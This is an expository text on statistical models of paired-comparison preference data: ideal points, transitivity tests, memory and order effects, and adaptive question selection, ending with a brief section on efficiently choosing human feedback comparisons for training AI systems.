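Unfolding provides an extra check without repeated questions. Suppose the taster's ideal point stays at 4 throughout a session, and one of the six answers is a slip. A slip on B and C, or on A and D, gives answers that match a neighbouring order on the scale, so it looks like a real change of preference. A slip on any of the other four pairs produces a circle or an order that no ideal point could generate.

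### The dispute over independence

The two approaches make different assumptions about how quickly preferences change. If the ideal point takes a new, independent value for every answer, two answers about A and D agree with probability .631² + .369², or 53%. If it takes a new value only between sessions, two answers about that pair in the same session always agree. The long-run proportion of choices of A is the same in both cases.

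| What happens to the taster | Choices of A over D | Agreement within a session | Agreement between distant sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideal point for every answer | 63% | 53% | 53% |
| New ideal point for every session | 63% | 100% | 53% |
| Ideal point drifts, with correlation .9 within a session | 63% | 86% | 53% |
| Steady ideal point of 4, slips in 36.9% of answers | 63% | 53% | 53% |

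The statistical test in *Transitivity of preferences* assumes that a person's answers are independent and that their probabilities stay constant throughout the experiment. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains why. Five options form ten pairs, and describing how often a person gives each possible set of ten answers takes 1,023 free parameters. If the answers are independent, it takes only ten, one choice probability for each pair. The researchers put other questions between related pairs to make independence more plausible.

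They also object to explaining variation in choices as error. Someone who chooses each of two options about half the time would need an error rate close to 50%, and one earlier study that attributed circular answers to errors had to allow error rates above 25%. This objection is strong against a model with one fixed preference but weaker against Birnbaum's, which allows the preference to change between sessions.

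Birnbaum found signs of dependence in the data of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Each of the 18 participants went through all the pairs 20 times. For 15 of them, the answers in two rounds agreed less the further apart the rounds were. If the answers had been independent with constant probabilities, a result this lopsided would occur only 0.4% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra, a few people followed one transitive order perfectly for at least 40 answers and later followed the opposite order just as perfectly. Someone who drew a new order for every answer would almost never do this.

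*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) reports similar results from three larger experiments with 136 people. In the first experiment, participants came to two sessions a week apart. Most of the 136 violated independence or constant probabilities, but very few had systematically circular preferences.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that included Regenwetter, disputed the evidence in *Reply*. They applied an existing test that counts how often a person changes their choice from one presentation of a pair to the next. Only about 3% of 540 tests rejected independence, no more than chance would produce. They also reported that two tests Birnbaum had introduced in 2012 had unknown false-alarm rates, that he had used only a third of the data, and that his results did not replicate for the same participants in the other two thirds. Birnbaum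 replied that in their own simulations his procedure had a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, compared with the intended 5%.

The switching test may be too weak to detect a changing preference. If the taster's 20 answers about A and D are independent, the researcher expects about nine switches, and a significant result requires four or fewer. A slowly drifting ideal point could easily produce five or six. Birnbaum's comparison of whole rounds combines all the pairs, so it can detect drift too small to show up in any single pair.

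Cha and colleagues are right, however, that the triangle inequality does not require independence. If a person's mixture of orders changes during the experiment, the average of those mixtures is still a mixture of orders. Only the statistical test needs independent answers. When repeated answers resemble each other, choice proportions vary more than the test allows for, which should cause too many rejections. Such dependence therefore does not explain why so few participants failed the test.

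Birnbaum's 2021 experiment compared how often people reversed their answers over short and long intervals. Twenty-four students chose between gambles in 30 sessions, and each question appeared twice per session. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random. The other 22 reversed their answers 13.5% of the time within sessions and 18.1% of the time between sessions, a significant difference. For 21 of them, reversals became more frequent as the number of sessions between the two answers increased, and this trend was significant for 15.

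This is good evidence that most participants did not form a new preference for every answer. But under the true-and-error model's assumptions, errors caused most of the reversals. A reversal rate of 13.5% corresponds to an error rate of about 7%. If true preferences also differ between two sessions about 6% of the time, the reversal rate rises to 18.1%. This calculation is rough because it treats all participants and pairs as alike.

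The experiment also included a participant whose circular preferences the triangle inequality did not detect. This participant answered every question in the last eight sessions in the same circular way, but their overall proportions satisfied the inequality for all four sets of gambles. Seven of the 22 participants showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. The gambles came from a study designed to provoke such preferences, so this share would probably be lower for ordinary choices.

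*Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to one of Birnbaum's earlier reanalyses, notes that not everyone accepts his true-and-error model as the best test of transitivity, but describes it as a logically coherent alternative.

### When preferences move within a session

The true-and-error model assumes that a person's preference does not change between two presentations of the same question. Birnbaum's participants finished all 30 sessions within two hours, so a session lasted at most four minutes on average. If preferences can change between sessions this short, they can presumably also change during them, and the model counts any such change as error.

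In the extreme case, the ideal point takes a new value for every answer. The taster then reverses on A and D in 47% of sessions, and the researcher calculates an error rate of 36.9% and a true share of 1. The researcher would conclude that the taster always prefers A but often answers in error, when in fact every answer reflects the taster's preference at that moment. More data would not correct the mistake. Birnbaum shows that a model with one steady preference and independent errors can make exactly the same predictions as a model with independent choices and no errors.

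If the ideal point moves only a little between presentations, the researcher makes a smaller mistake in the same direction. Suppose that the ideal points at the two presentations have a correlation of .9, so that the shift between them has a standard deviation of 0.67 units. A taster who makes no response errors then reverses on A and D in 13.6% of sessions, almost exactly the average rate in Birnbaum's experiment. The researcher would infer an error rate of 7.3% and adjust the share of sessions in which the taster prefers A from .631 to .653.

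These corrections also understate how much the ideal point varies. On A and B, the same taster reverses in 1.9% of sessions, and the correction lowers the share that prefers A from .023 to .014. Drawing the line of normal scores through the corrected shares for the pairs A-B and A-D gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.34 for the ideal point instead of 1.5.

Comparing error rates across pairs can help distinguish a changed preference from a response error. In this example, the apparent error rate is 7.3% for A and D but 0.9% for A and B, because the midpoint of A and D is closer to the mean ideal point. A taster who sometimes picks up the wrong glass should do so about equally often with every pair. Evaluation noise could also make some pairs more error-prone than others, but it would cause more reversals in a narrow pair than in a wide one with the same midpoint, whereas a moving ideal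 point causes equally many in both.

In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020*, Birnbaum and Quan simulated preferences that changed within sessions. The tests correctly rejected the true-and-error model for these data, and the test for transitivity still gave the right answer. This is reassuring for gradual or occasional changes, but it cannot apply to the extreme case, in which the model fits the answers perfectly and only its interpretation is wrong.

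Questions with an obvious answer give a more direct estimate of the slip rate. For lemonades at 5 and 14, the midpoint is 9.5, and the taster's ideal point lies above it on only about one occasion in 8,000. So nearly every choice of the sweeter glass must be a slip, however quickly the ideal point moves.

It is hard to know what is obvious to the person. Birnbaum included two questions in each session in which one gamble was at least as good as the other in every outcome. Five of the 22 participants chose the worse gamble more than half the time, and two of them did so every time. These two were 99% consistent within sessions, so slips can't explain their answers. They apparently chose the gamble with the smaller range of prizes throughout the experiment and didn't notice that it was worse in these questions.

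## Asking one person repeatedly or many people once

To estimate one person's choice probabilities, a researcher has to ask that person the same question many times. But the person may remember earlier answers, respond to the order of the options, or settle on a preference along the way. Researchers often avoid these problems by asking many people once, but then they can't tell whether the answers vary because people disagree or because each person's own choices vary.

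### Memory

Carroll and De Soete think it is unrealistic to assume that a person's repeated choices between familiar options, such as well-known politicians, are independent. People remember what they chose and like to appear consistent, so their later answers resemble their earlier ones.

*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) describes a pilot study in which people were repeatedly offered pairs of wagers for small sums of money. The two wagers in a pair had the same average payoff, yet people almost always repeated their earlier choice, even when the researchers reversed the order of the wagers and inserted other offers in between. Participants' remarks suggested that they remembered their answers.

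Suppose the taster's ideal point takes a new value each time they compare B and C. Two answers should then differ 47% of the time. If the taster instead repeats the previous answer from memory half of the time, successive answers differ only 23% of the time. The taster still chooses B 36.9% of the time in the long run, but fifty answers now give about as much information as 17 independent ones. If the taster always repeated the first answer, further questions would add no information, and the preference would look fixed.

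Memory can also hide response errors. In the true-and-error model, people with an error rate of 10% give different answers 18% of the time when asked the same question twice. If they repeat their first answer from memory half of the time, even when it was wrong, only 9% of the repeated answers differ, and the researcher infers an error rate of less than 5%.

### The order of presentation

The order of the options can shift choices too. Suppose the taster is thirstier for the first glass, which adds 1.5 to its attraction under the squared-distance rule. This moves the point of indifference by 1.5 divided by the gap, or half a unit for B and C. The taster chooses B whenever the ideal point is below 4 (50% of the time) if B comes first, but only when it is below 3 (25% of the time) if C comes first.

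If each glass comes first equally often, the taster chooses B 37.6% of the time, close to the 36.9% without an order effect. However, a taster whose ideal point stayed at 3.8 would always choose whichever of B and C came first, so reversing the order would make a steady preference look unsteady. The researcher therefore needs to record the order and analyse the two orders separately, which leaves half as many answers for each. This matters most for narrow pairs, because for A and D, with a gap of 9, the same thirst moves the point of indifference by only 0.17.

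### Practice

After the pilot study, Davidson and Marschak never showed anyone the same pair of wagers twice. In the main experiment, 17 students each made 319 choices over three sessions a few days apart. Most belonged to sets of three. Half of the sets tested for circular preferences among three wagers, and the other half tested for circular comparisons of differences in value. Choosing at random would produce a circle in 25% of the sets. The students produced circles in 13.4% of the sets in the first session, 10.5% in the second and 7.4% in the third.

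The students may have been working out what they wanted, or they may have adopted a simple rule. For example, someone who always chose the wager with the smaller difference between its two outcomes would never produce a circle. Davidson and Marschak found no student who followed such a rule throughout. The share of choices favouring the higher average payoff rose over the three sessions, from 65.3% to 69.2% and then 70.2%. But most of that rise came between the first two sessions, whereas the clearest fall in circles came between the second and third.

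Economists use the term *preference refinement* for a narrowing of the spread of a person's valuations around a stable average. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, looked for it in an earlier experiment with 327 students at Colorado State University. Each student made 155 choices in random order, involving four private goods, six public goods and eleven sums of money. The private goods included a restaurant meal, and the public goods included a wildlife refuge. Kingsley assumed that the standard deviation of the valuations at the jth choice was λ + β/j, so that a positive β means refinement:

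| | λ | β | First choice | Tenth choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 370 | 334 | $704 | $403 | $372 |
| Private goods | 203 | 305 | $508 | $234 | $205 |

Both values of β differed significantly from zero. The formula always puts 90% of any long-run change in the first ten choices, so it cannot show precisely when people settled. Kingsley also assumed that all students valued a given good equally, so the standard deviation includes disagreement between them, and the final $372 does not measure how uncertain any one student was. This disagreement was probably about the same at the end of the session as at the beginning, so the decline still suggests that individual students became more consistent.

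At the end, the experimenters repeated some of the questions without announcing it. They retested every choice that conflicted with the student's overall ranking of the items, along with ten consistent choices per student. Students reversed 61.2% of the inconsistent choices but only 8.9% of the consistent ones. Kingsley concludes that the students were trying to express their true preferences and not just repeating themselves. The result is evidence against a strong memory effect, but it isn't further evidence of refinement. The taster with a moving ideal point chooses C over D 97.7% of the time. If the taster chooses D once, the next answer will almost certainly be C, even though the taster's preferences haven't become more settled.

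### Moral choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study had ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20. A also had more elderly dependants, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours after the transplant. Participants chose A in 63% of their answers.

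The analysis covered the 52 participants who had answered at least half of the questions. On three pairs that almost everyone judged alike, more than 99% of a participant's answers agreed with that participant's usual choice. On the three disputed pairs, average agreement was between 86% and 88%, so two randomly chosen answers from the same participant to the same pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs.

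Accidental clicks can't explain much of this. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient was about to receive the kidney and let them go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one disputed pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the others took 9.1. On the disputed pairs, answers changed most when a model fitted to all of the participant's choices gave the two patients similar scores. A moving preference that often crossed the point of indifference would produce this pattern, but so would evaluation noise.

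A larger study produced similar results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had an advantage over the other. The study also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart two sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that some preferences drifted over days, beyond random variation between answers.

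Both teams randomly switched the patients between left and right, so some of the changes in answers may come from the patients' positions. If a participant favoured the patient on the left in close cases, switching sides would have changed the answer even if their moral outlook had stayed the same.

Consistent answers are no easier to interpret than inconsistent ones. Keswani and colleagues found that the participants with the most stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

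### What the remedies cost

Spacing the sessions gives people time to forget their earlier answers, but many drop out. Of the 82 people Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their larger study, 29 answered every question. Of the 1,227 people in the later study who passed the attention checks, 132 completed all five sessions. Those who stay may have steadier preferences than those who leave. With longer intervals, the data will also include slow changes in preference, which is a drawback if the researcher wants to know how much someone's choices vary within a day.

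Filler questions use up a person's patience. In both of the larger kidney studies, only 12 of the 60 questions in a session belonged to repeated pairs. The researchers could use the other answers to fit models, but for a researcher interested only in the repeated pairs, four fifths of the session would have served only to disguise them. Davidson and Marschak also found that fillers don't always work.

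Unfolding offers another option. Instead of repeating the lemonades at 2 and 5, the researcher can use other pairs with the same midpoint, 3.5. Under vacillation alone, all of these pairs have the same choice probability, and there is no earlier answer to the same question to remember. However, the probabilities no longer match if the taster compares with evaluation noise (τ = 3), or if missing sweetness matters three times as much as excess:

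| Pair | Vacillation only | With evaluation noise | With unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | .369 | .441 | .309 |
| 2 and 5 | .369 | .391 | .202 |
| 1 and 6 | .369 | .378 | .122 |
| 0 and 7 | .369 | .374 | .067 |

The researcher can treat these pairs as replications only after checking that the gap makes no difference. If the gap matters, the average over the four pairs would describe none of them. The method also requires knowing positions on the scale, which repeating an identical pair does not.

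### One answer from each of many people

Carroll and De Soete note that researchers usually get replications from different people and often treat them as if they came from a single person. Each person answers a question only once, so nobody can remember an earlier answer to it. But a difference between two answers may come from the people or from the occasions, as it may for the students who chose among celebrities.

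Suppose that each person's ideal point varies around a personal average with a standard deviation of 1.5. The personal averages also differ, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the researcher asks each person once, both kinds of variation contribute to the answers. When they are independent, their variances add up:

1.5² + 2² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 = 2.5²

The pooled ideal points therefore have a standard deviation of 2.5. The shares of people who choose the lower option are .115 for A and B, .274 for A and C, .421 for B and C, .579 for A and D, .726 for B and D, and .885 for C and D. From these shares, the researcher can correctly calculate the 2.5 but cannot divide it into 1.5 and 2. Two very different groups would produce exactly the same six numbers:

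| Group | Standard deviation between people | Standard deviation within a person | Share who would change their answer about glasses at 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady people who disagree | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| People who differ and vacillate | 2 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Alike people who vacillate | 0 | 2.5 | 50% |

For some purposes, the difference doesn't matter. A café that wants to know how many customers will order the sweeter lemonade today needs only the pooled distribution. But the difference matters if the café wants to prepare a personal recipe for each regular customer. Personal recipes could always suit every customer in the first group, but in the last group they would be no better than a single shared recipe, because everyone's best fixed recipe has the same sweetness, 4.

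Real groups probably contain both kinds of variation, and both the differences between people and the inconsistency within them seem substantial. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to each participant's choices and used them to predict the answer to every possible pair of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. An artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule would have reached only 89% across sessions, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. The comparison probably understates how much people differ, since the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so contained less random error.

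Differences between people also matter for prediction. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used kidney-allocation choices made over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted choices better than a model of the whole group.

### What a second answer adds

The last column of the table of groups suggests a way to divide the pooled variation. The glasses at 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the group's mean, 4, so half of each group chooses the less sweet one. If the researcher asks everyone the same question again after their ideal points have had time to change, the share of people who give a different answer is

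arccos(r)/π

where r is the share of the pooled variance that comes from differences between people. In the middle group, r is 4/6.25 = .64, which gives 28%. The researcher can reverse the calculation to find r from the observed share of changed answers. Multiplying r by 6.25 then gives the variance between people, and the remainder is the variance within a person.

Two answers from each of 200 people give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changed answers is about 22% to 34%, so r could be anywhere between .48 and .78. Memory also biases the result. If half of the people repeat a remembered answer, only 14% change theirs, and the researcher calculates an r of .91 and a standard deviation within a person of 0.77 instead of 1.5. Response errors have the opposite effect, because they add changed answers that look like vacillation.

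The calculation also assumes that everyone vacillates equally. But 28% of people would still change their answer between two occasions if 44% never changed theirs and the other 56% chose at random each time. Two answers per person are not enough to distinguish this group from the one in the table. If each person answered on ten independent occasions, 44% of this group would give the same answer every time, compared with 29% if everyone vacillated with a standard deviation of 1.5.

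### The distribution of ideal points in a population

Tatli and colleagues recommend one answer per person when the researcher only wants to know how ideal points are distributed in a population. They give the example of an ice cream company that needs to know which flavours many people would like, but not who those people are. They also suggest starting from this distribution to learn a new customer's taste with fewer questions. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Distance Measurements*, Tatli, Nowak and Vinayak reach a similar conclusion for people who rate how far an item is from their ideal. One noisy rating from each person can be enough to find the distribution, while learning each person's preference would take several.

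Asking each person for only one choice makes the estimate less precise. In the pooled example, 15.8% of ideal points lie between 3.5, the midpoint of B and C, and 4.5, the midpoint of A and D. If 500 people choose between B and C and another 500 choose between A and D, the researcher has to estimate this share by subtracting one estimated share from another, with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If the same 500 people answer both questions while their ideal points stay the same, the researcher can count those who choose C over B and A over D, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. So it helps to ask different questions close together, whereas measuring vacillation requires repeating a question after the ideal point has had time to move.

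When options differ in several respects, one answer per person leaves the distribution uncertain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the work of Tatli and colleagues to show that pooled paired comparisons cannot reveal how common each complete preference order is, though they can set limits. In the pooled example, 73% of people choose C over A, 58% choose it over B and 89% choose it over D. Without assuming a scale, the researcher can conclude that at most 58% like C best, since all of them must prefer it to B. At least 19% must like C best, because at most 81% prefer A, B or D to C (27% + 42% + 12%, rounded). If all the options lie on one known scale, the share who like C best is exactly 46%.

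For options with several attributes, Tatli and colleagues propose similar upper and lower limits. They also suggest assuming that neighbouring regions contain similar shares of people, so that the researcher can calculate a single distribution. That distribution depends on the assumption as well as on the answers.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies people who give each attribute of an option a fixed weight and prefer the option with the larger weighted total. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and therefore the option with the highest average value. But it isn't enough to find how much the weights vary between people, so the researcher can't tell whether everyone is moderately happy with that option or some love it and others hate it. A second answer from each person can remove much of this uncertainty.

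Two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of the weights people give to attributes, provided that there are very many people and the options are varied enough to ask about any trade-off between attributes. With two answers from each person, the researcher can see, for example, whether the people who choose the cheaper holiday also choose the quieter one. In the basic model, each person's weights stay fixed, so all variation is between people. Ge and colleagues extend the result to people who answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But their model has no ideal points, because more of an attribute is either always better or always worse for a given person.

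## Choosing questions and estimating an ideal point that moves

Most people will answer only a limited number of questions about lemonade, so a researcher who wants to estimate one person's ideal-point distribution, rather than a population's, has to choose the pairs carefully. We assume for now that the researcher knows the options' positions, that there is no noise, and that the ideal point is drawn independently for each answer from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ.

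### The likelihood of a set of answers

The line of normal scores gives quick estimates of μ and σ, but it cannot use a proportion of 0 or 1, and it gives a proportion based on 5 answers the same weight as one based on 50. The *likelihood* solves both problems. It is the probability that a given μ and σ would produce exactly the answers the researcher received. If the taster answers nₖ times about pair k, with midpoint mₖ, and chooses the lower option rₖ times, the likelihood is the product over all pairs of

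pₖ^(rₖ) × (1 − pₖ)^(nₖ − rₖ), where pₖ = Φ((mₖ − μ)/σ).

*Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the μ and σ that make this product largest. Suppose the taster chooses A over C in 4 of 20 answers and B over D in 17 of 20. The best-fitting values are μ = 3.84 and σ = 1.60. The answers are 1.13 times as probable under these values as under the true ones, μ = 4 and σ = 1.5, so the data hardly distinguish the two pairs. The answers are 7 times as probable under the best-fitting values as under μ = 4 and σ = 3.

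With few answers, maximum likelihood can badly underestimate σ. If the taster answers each of these two questions only five times, there is an 18% chance that they choose C over A and B over D every time. A steady ideal point anywhere between 2.5 and 5.5 fits these ten answers perfectly, so the estimate of σ is zero.

*Bayesian* estimation is more cautious. The researcher states in advance how credible each value is (the *prior*), multiplies this by the likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. Suppose the researcher knows that μ is 4 and considers 0.5, 1.5 and 3 equally credible values of σ. After the same ten answers, the posterior probabilities of these values are 83%, 15% and 2%. The researcher now favours a small spread but has not ruled out the true one. With so few answers, though, the result depends heavily on the prior.

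Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent. If the person remembers earlier answers, the estimates can look more precise than they are. To allow for evaluation noise, the researcher can replace σ with √(σ² + τ²/g²) and also estimate τ, if the pairs have different gaps.

### How many repeats a pair needs

If the true choice probability is p, the proportion observed in n independent answers has a standard error of

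√(p(1 − p)/n).

For A and D, where p is .63, the standard error is about .11 after 20 repeats and about .06 after 60. Halving it takes four times as many answers. With 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs roughly from .42 to .84, so the researcher cannot tell whether the taster chooses A or D more often.

### Which pairs are informative

However often the researcher repeats A and D, the answers reveal only how many standard deviations the midpoint, 4.5, lies above the mean. A mean of 4.25 with a standard deviation of 0.75 gives the same probability as a mean of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 3. Separating the two quantities takes at least two midpoints, and the choice of midpoints determines which quantity the researcher learns more about. For 60 answers from the taster, the approximate standard errors are:

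| Pairs used | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A–D, 60 times | no estimate | no estimate |
| B–C and A–D, 30 times each | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| A–C and B–D, 30 times each | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| A–B and C–D, 30 times each | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| All six, 10 times each | 0.31 | 0.33 |

These figures come from the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. An answer about a midpoint t standard deviations from the mean contributes w/σ² to the information about μ and t²w/σ² to the information about σ, where

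w = φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))]

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. When the midpoints are symmetric around the mean, as here, each standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Since w is largest at t = 0, midpoints near the mean locate it best. But a midpoint exactly at the mean says nothing about the spread, because the taster then chooses each option half the time whatever σ is. The spread shows up most clearly about 1.6 standard deviations out, where the taster chooses one of the options 94% of the time.

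Response errors are a reason not to go that far. If the taster slips in 2% of answers, A is chosen over B in 4.2% of cases instead of 2.3%. A researcher who ignored slips and used only A–B and C–D would estimate σ at 1.74, even with unlimited data. Using A–C and B–D instead would give an estimate of 1.59, much closer to the true 1.5.

Wide gaps between the two options reduce the effect of evaluation noise, but *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* recommends a moderate gap. Its model adds an error to each squared distance, in proportion to that squared distance. For an ideal point of 4 and a midpoint of 5.5, answers are then most consistent at a gap of 3, which puts the lower option exactly at the ideal point, and they become close to random as the gap grows. The paper assumes rather than shows that people's errors behave this way, so a researcher should compare a moderate gap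 with a very wide one before relying on either.

Spreading the questions over all six pairs loses little precision compared with asking only the best two, and it lets the researcher check whether the distribution is normal. Ten answers about A and D give a standard error of .15 for that pair's probability, but fitting a normal curve to all 60 answers reduces it to .08, close to the .06 from asking about A and D all 60 times. This gain depends on the distance rule and the normal distribution. Repeating a single pair requires neither, so it is still the better design when the researcher only wants to know how often someone changes their answer.

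### Searching for an ideal point that stays put

If the ideal point never moves and every answer is correct, the researcher needs far fewer questions. Each answer rules out everything on one side of a midpoint, so the next question should split what remains. Suppose the ideal point stays at 4 and the researcher first offers A and D. Choosing A rules out everything above 4.5. Choosing C over A then rules out everything below 2.5, and choosing C over B rules out everything below 3.5. Three questions are enough to identify the correct region out of seven. With 100 lemonades there are 4,950 pairs and up to 4,951 regions, but 13 questions are enough.

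Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no method can beat this halving search on a line. For options that differ in d respects, their procedure skips every question whose answer follows from earlier answers. It finds a person's complete order of n options after an average number of questions proportional to d log n. If the researcher instead picks pairs at random, the person must compare almost every pair to reveal the complete order. These results assume that the options' positions are known and that the answers contain no errors. The average also assumes that all admissible orders are equally likely.

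Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, asked how precisely such answers locate the ideal point itself. They drew the options at random from a normal distribution of suitable width and assumed error-free answers. The number of questions needed to guarantee an error of at most ε then grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, and no other set of questions fixed in advance can do much better. If the researcher works in stages, drawing new options around the latest estimate and halving the search area each time, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For example, narrowing the ideal point down to a tenth of a unit on a 10-unit stretch of a line takes 99 questions with evenly spaced midpoints, but only 7 if each question halves the remaining interval.

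### What happens when the ideal point moves

For the taster whose ideal point varies around 4, the halving search goes to the wrong side of 4.5 at the first question 37% of the time. It can't return after this error, because every later pair has a midpoint above 4.5. The taster will usually choose the lower option in these pairs, so the search closes in on a point not far above 4.5 and looks more precise with each answer. If the search starts on the correct side, it can still go wrong at the next midpoint. Over all possible answers, the three-question search ends in the region that contains the mean 33% of the time.

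Whether repeating the whole search reveals the spread depends on how quickly the ideal point changes. If it changes with every answer, only 16% of searches end below 2.5 or above 5.5, although the ideal point is there on 32% of occasions. If it changes only from day to day, each day's search correctly finds that day's region, and a few months of searches would recover the distribution without any assumption about its shape.

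Jamieson and Nowak suggest repeating each question and taking a majority vote. If errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability at most p, which must be below one half, then R votes per question give the correct order with probability greater than

1 − 2n log₂(n) exp(−½(1 − 2p)²R).

The majority of the taster's answers about a pair shows which side of the pair's midpoint the median ideal point is on. For A and D, the majority is right 95% of the time with about 37 answers. A pair with a midpoint of 4.1 would need about 950, because the taster would choose the lower option only 52.7% of the time. Recording only which option won also discards the size of the majority, which is the evidence about the spread.

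A person may give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated. To handle such errors, Jamieson and Nowak ask about other options instead and count the answers as indirect votes on the original pair. This guarantees a correct order for only some of the options. They tested the method on people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, with the sounds placed in a plane. It used 14.5% of the comparisons and produced orders that disagreed with 31% of the judgments, compared with 23% for orders derived directly from the sounds' positions in the plane.

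One of Massimino and Davenport's noise models represents vacillation by adding a new normal error to the ideal point for every question. Their upper limit on the estimation error then includes a part proportional to the size of this movement, and adding questions does not shrink that part. The result doesn't cover a single scale, and it is no reason for discouragement there, because the limit applies to a method that tries to keep the number of contradicted answers small. Maximum likelihood uses the choice probabilities instead, so its error for the mean keeps falling as answers accumulate.

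The *binary search* in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) matches the taster's case more closely. It applies to questions whose probability of a "yes" rises along a scale, and it looks for the point where that probability crosses a chosen level. One example is finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where errors are most common close to the answer. The taster's probability of choosing the lower option rises with the midpoint in the same way. A search for the 50% level would find the median, and searches for the 16% and 84% levels would find the points one standard deviation on either side of the mean. Precise estimates need many questions, since halving the tolerated error in the probability takes about four times as many.

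### Searches that allow for noise

A Bayesian search never rules out a location completely. Suppose the researcher believes the mean is probably near 4.5, with a standard deviation of 3, and knows that σ is 1.5. If the taster then chooses D over A, the probability that the mean lies below 4.5 falls from 50% to 15%. The next question would have a midpoint near 6.6. The taster would choose the lower option 96% of the time, and that choice would start to move the estimate back down.

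*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) chooses each question by its *information gain*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the ideal point. A good question is one that the person would answer reliably but whose answer is hard to predict from the responses so far. On a line, this roughly means choosing two options whose midpoint is at the centre of the current belief about the ideal point. Calculating the gain for every pair is slow, so the paper develops two faster approximations.

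For one of these they proved a limit on the average number of questions needed to shrink the uncertainty to a chosen size. Without noise, the number grows with the logarithm of the precision, as in the halving search. Noise adds a term roughly inversely proportional to the variance the researcher will accept, consistent with the rule that halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. The proof assumes that the ideal point is fixed and lies in two or more dimensions, that answers are independent, that the noise is logistic with known strength, and that the researcher can create any pair. Even when the volume of uncertainty is small, the error can still be large in some directions.

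Canal and colleagues tested the methods with simulated choices among 10,000 foods, whose positions they had estimated from people's similarity judgments. Both approximations clearly beat the earlier searches by Massimino and Davenport and by Jamieson and Nowak, even when the simulated noise followed a different curve from the one the methods assumed. Random pairs with a Bayesian estimate also beat the earlier searches, so modelling the noise helped more than choosing questions cleverly with a method that ignored it.

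### When the spread is unknown too

In one dimension, one of the noise settings that Canal and colleagues used is the same as Sixtl's model, which makes the same predictions as a moving ideal point. Their search would therefore work for a taster whose ideal point moves, but it would find only the mean, because they fixed the strength of the noise beforehand from the similarity judgments. If the researcher in the example wrongly assumed that σ was 0.5, the probability that the mean was below 4.5 would be only 5% after the choice of D, instead of 15%.

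The best questions are different when the same answers are also used to estimate the spread, because always placing the midpoint at the current estimate of the mean gives almost no information about σ. *D-optimal design* chooses questions that minimise the joint uncertainty about all the unknowns. For a normal ideal-point distribution, it places midpoints about 1.14 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which for the taster are 2.3 and 5.7. These positions depend on μ and σ, which the researcher is still estimating, so it is sensible to start with widely spread midpoints and move them as the estimates improve. The questions should keep alternating between the two sides. If all the low midpoints came in the first week and all the high ones in the second, a shift in the mean would look like a change in the spread.

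The spread, σ, remains uncertain even with good questions. With 60 answers about A–C and B–D, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. Reducing its half-width to 0.2 would take about 500 answers.

### Adaptive methods in learning from human feedback

Developers of AI systems must also choose which questions to ask when they collect people's comparisons of a system's outputs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared the usual approach, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of random pairs, with several alternatives. They simulated noisy choices among 100 items with known scores and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with those scores. Their own method, *Swiss InfoGain*, is partly based on chess tournaments. It works in rounds and favours pairs whose predicted choice probability p is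 closest to 1/2, which are the pairs with the largest p(1 − p).

Swiss InfoGain did best over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Comparing every pair of items and counting wins clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons, and the usual approach needed more than 17,500 to do so. It is less clear how much work Swiss InfoGain saves. The article reports about 550 comparisons in one experiment and an average of just under 2,500 in another.

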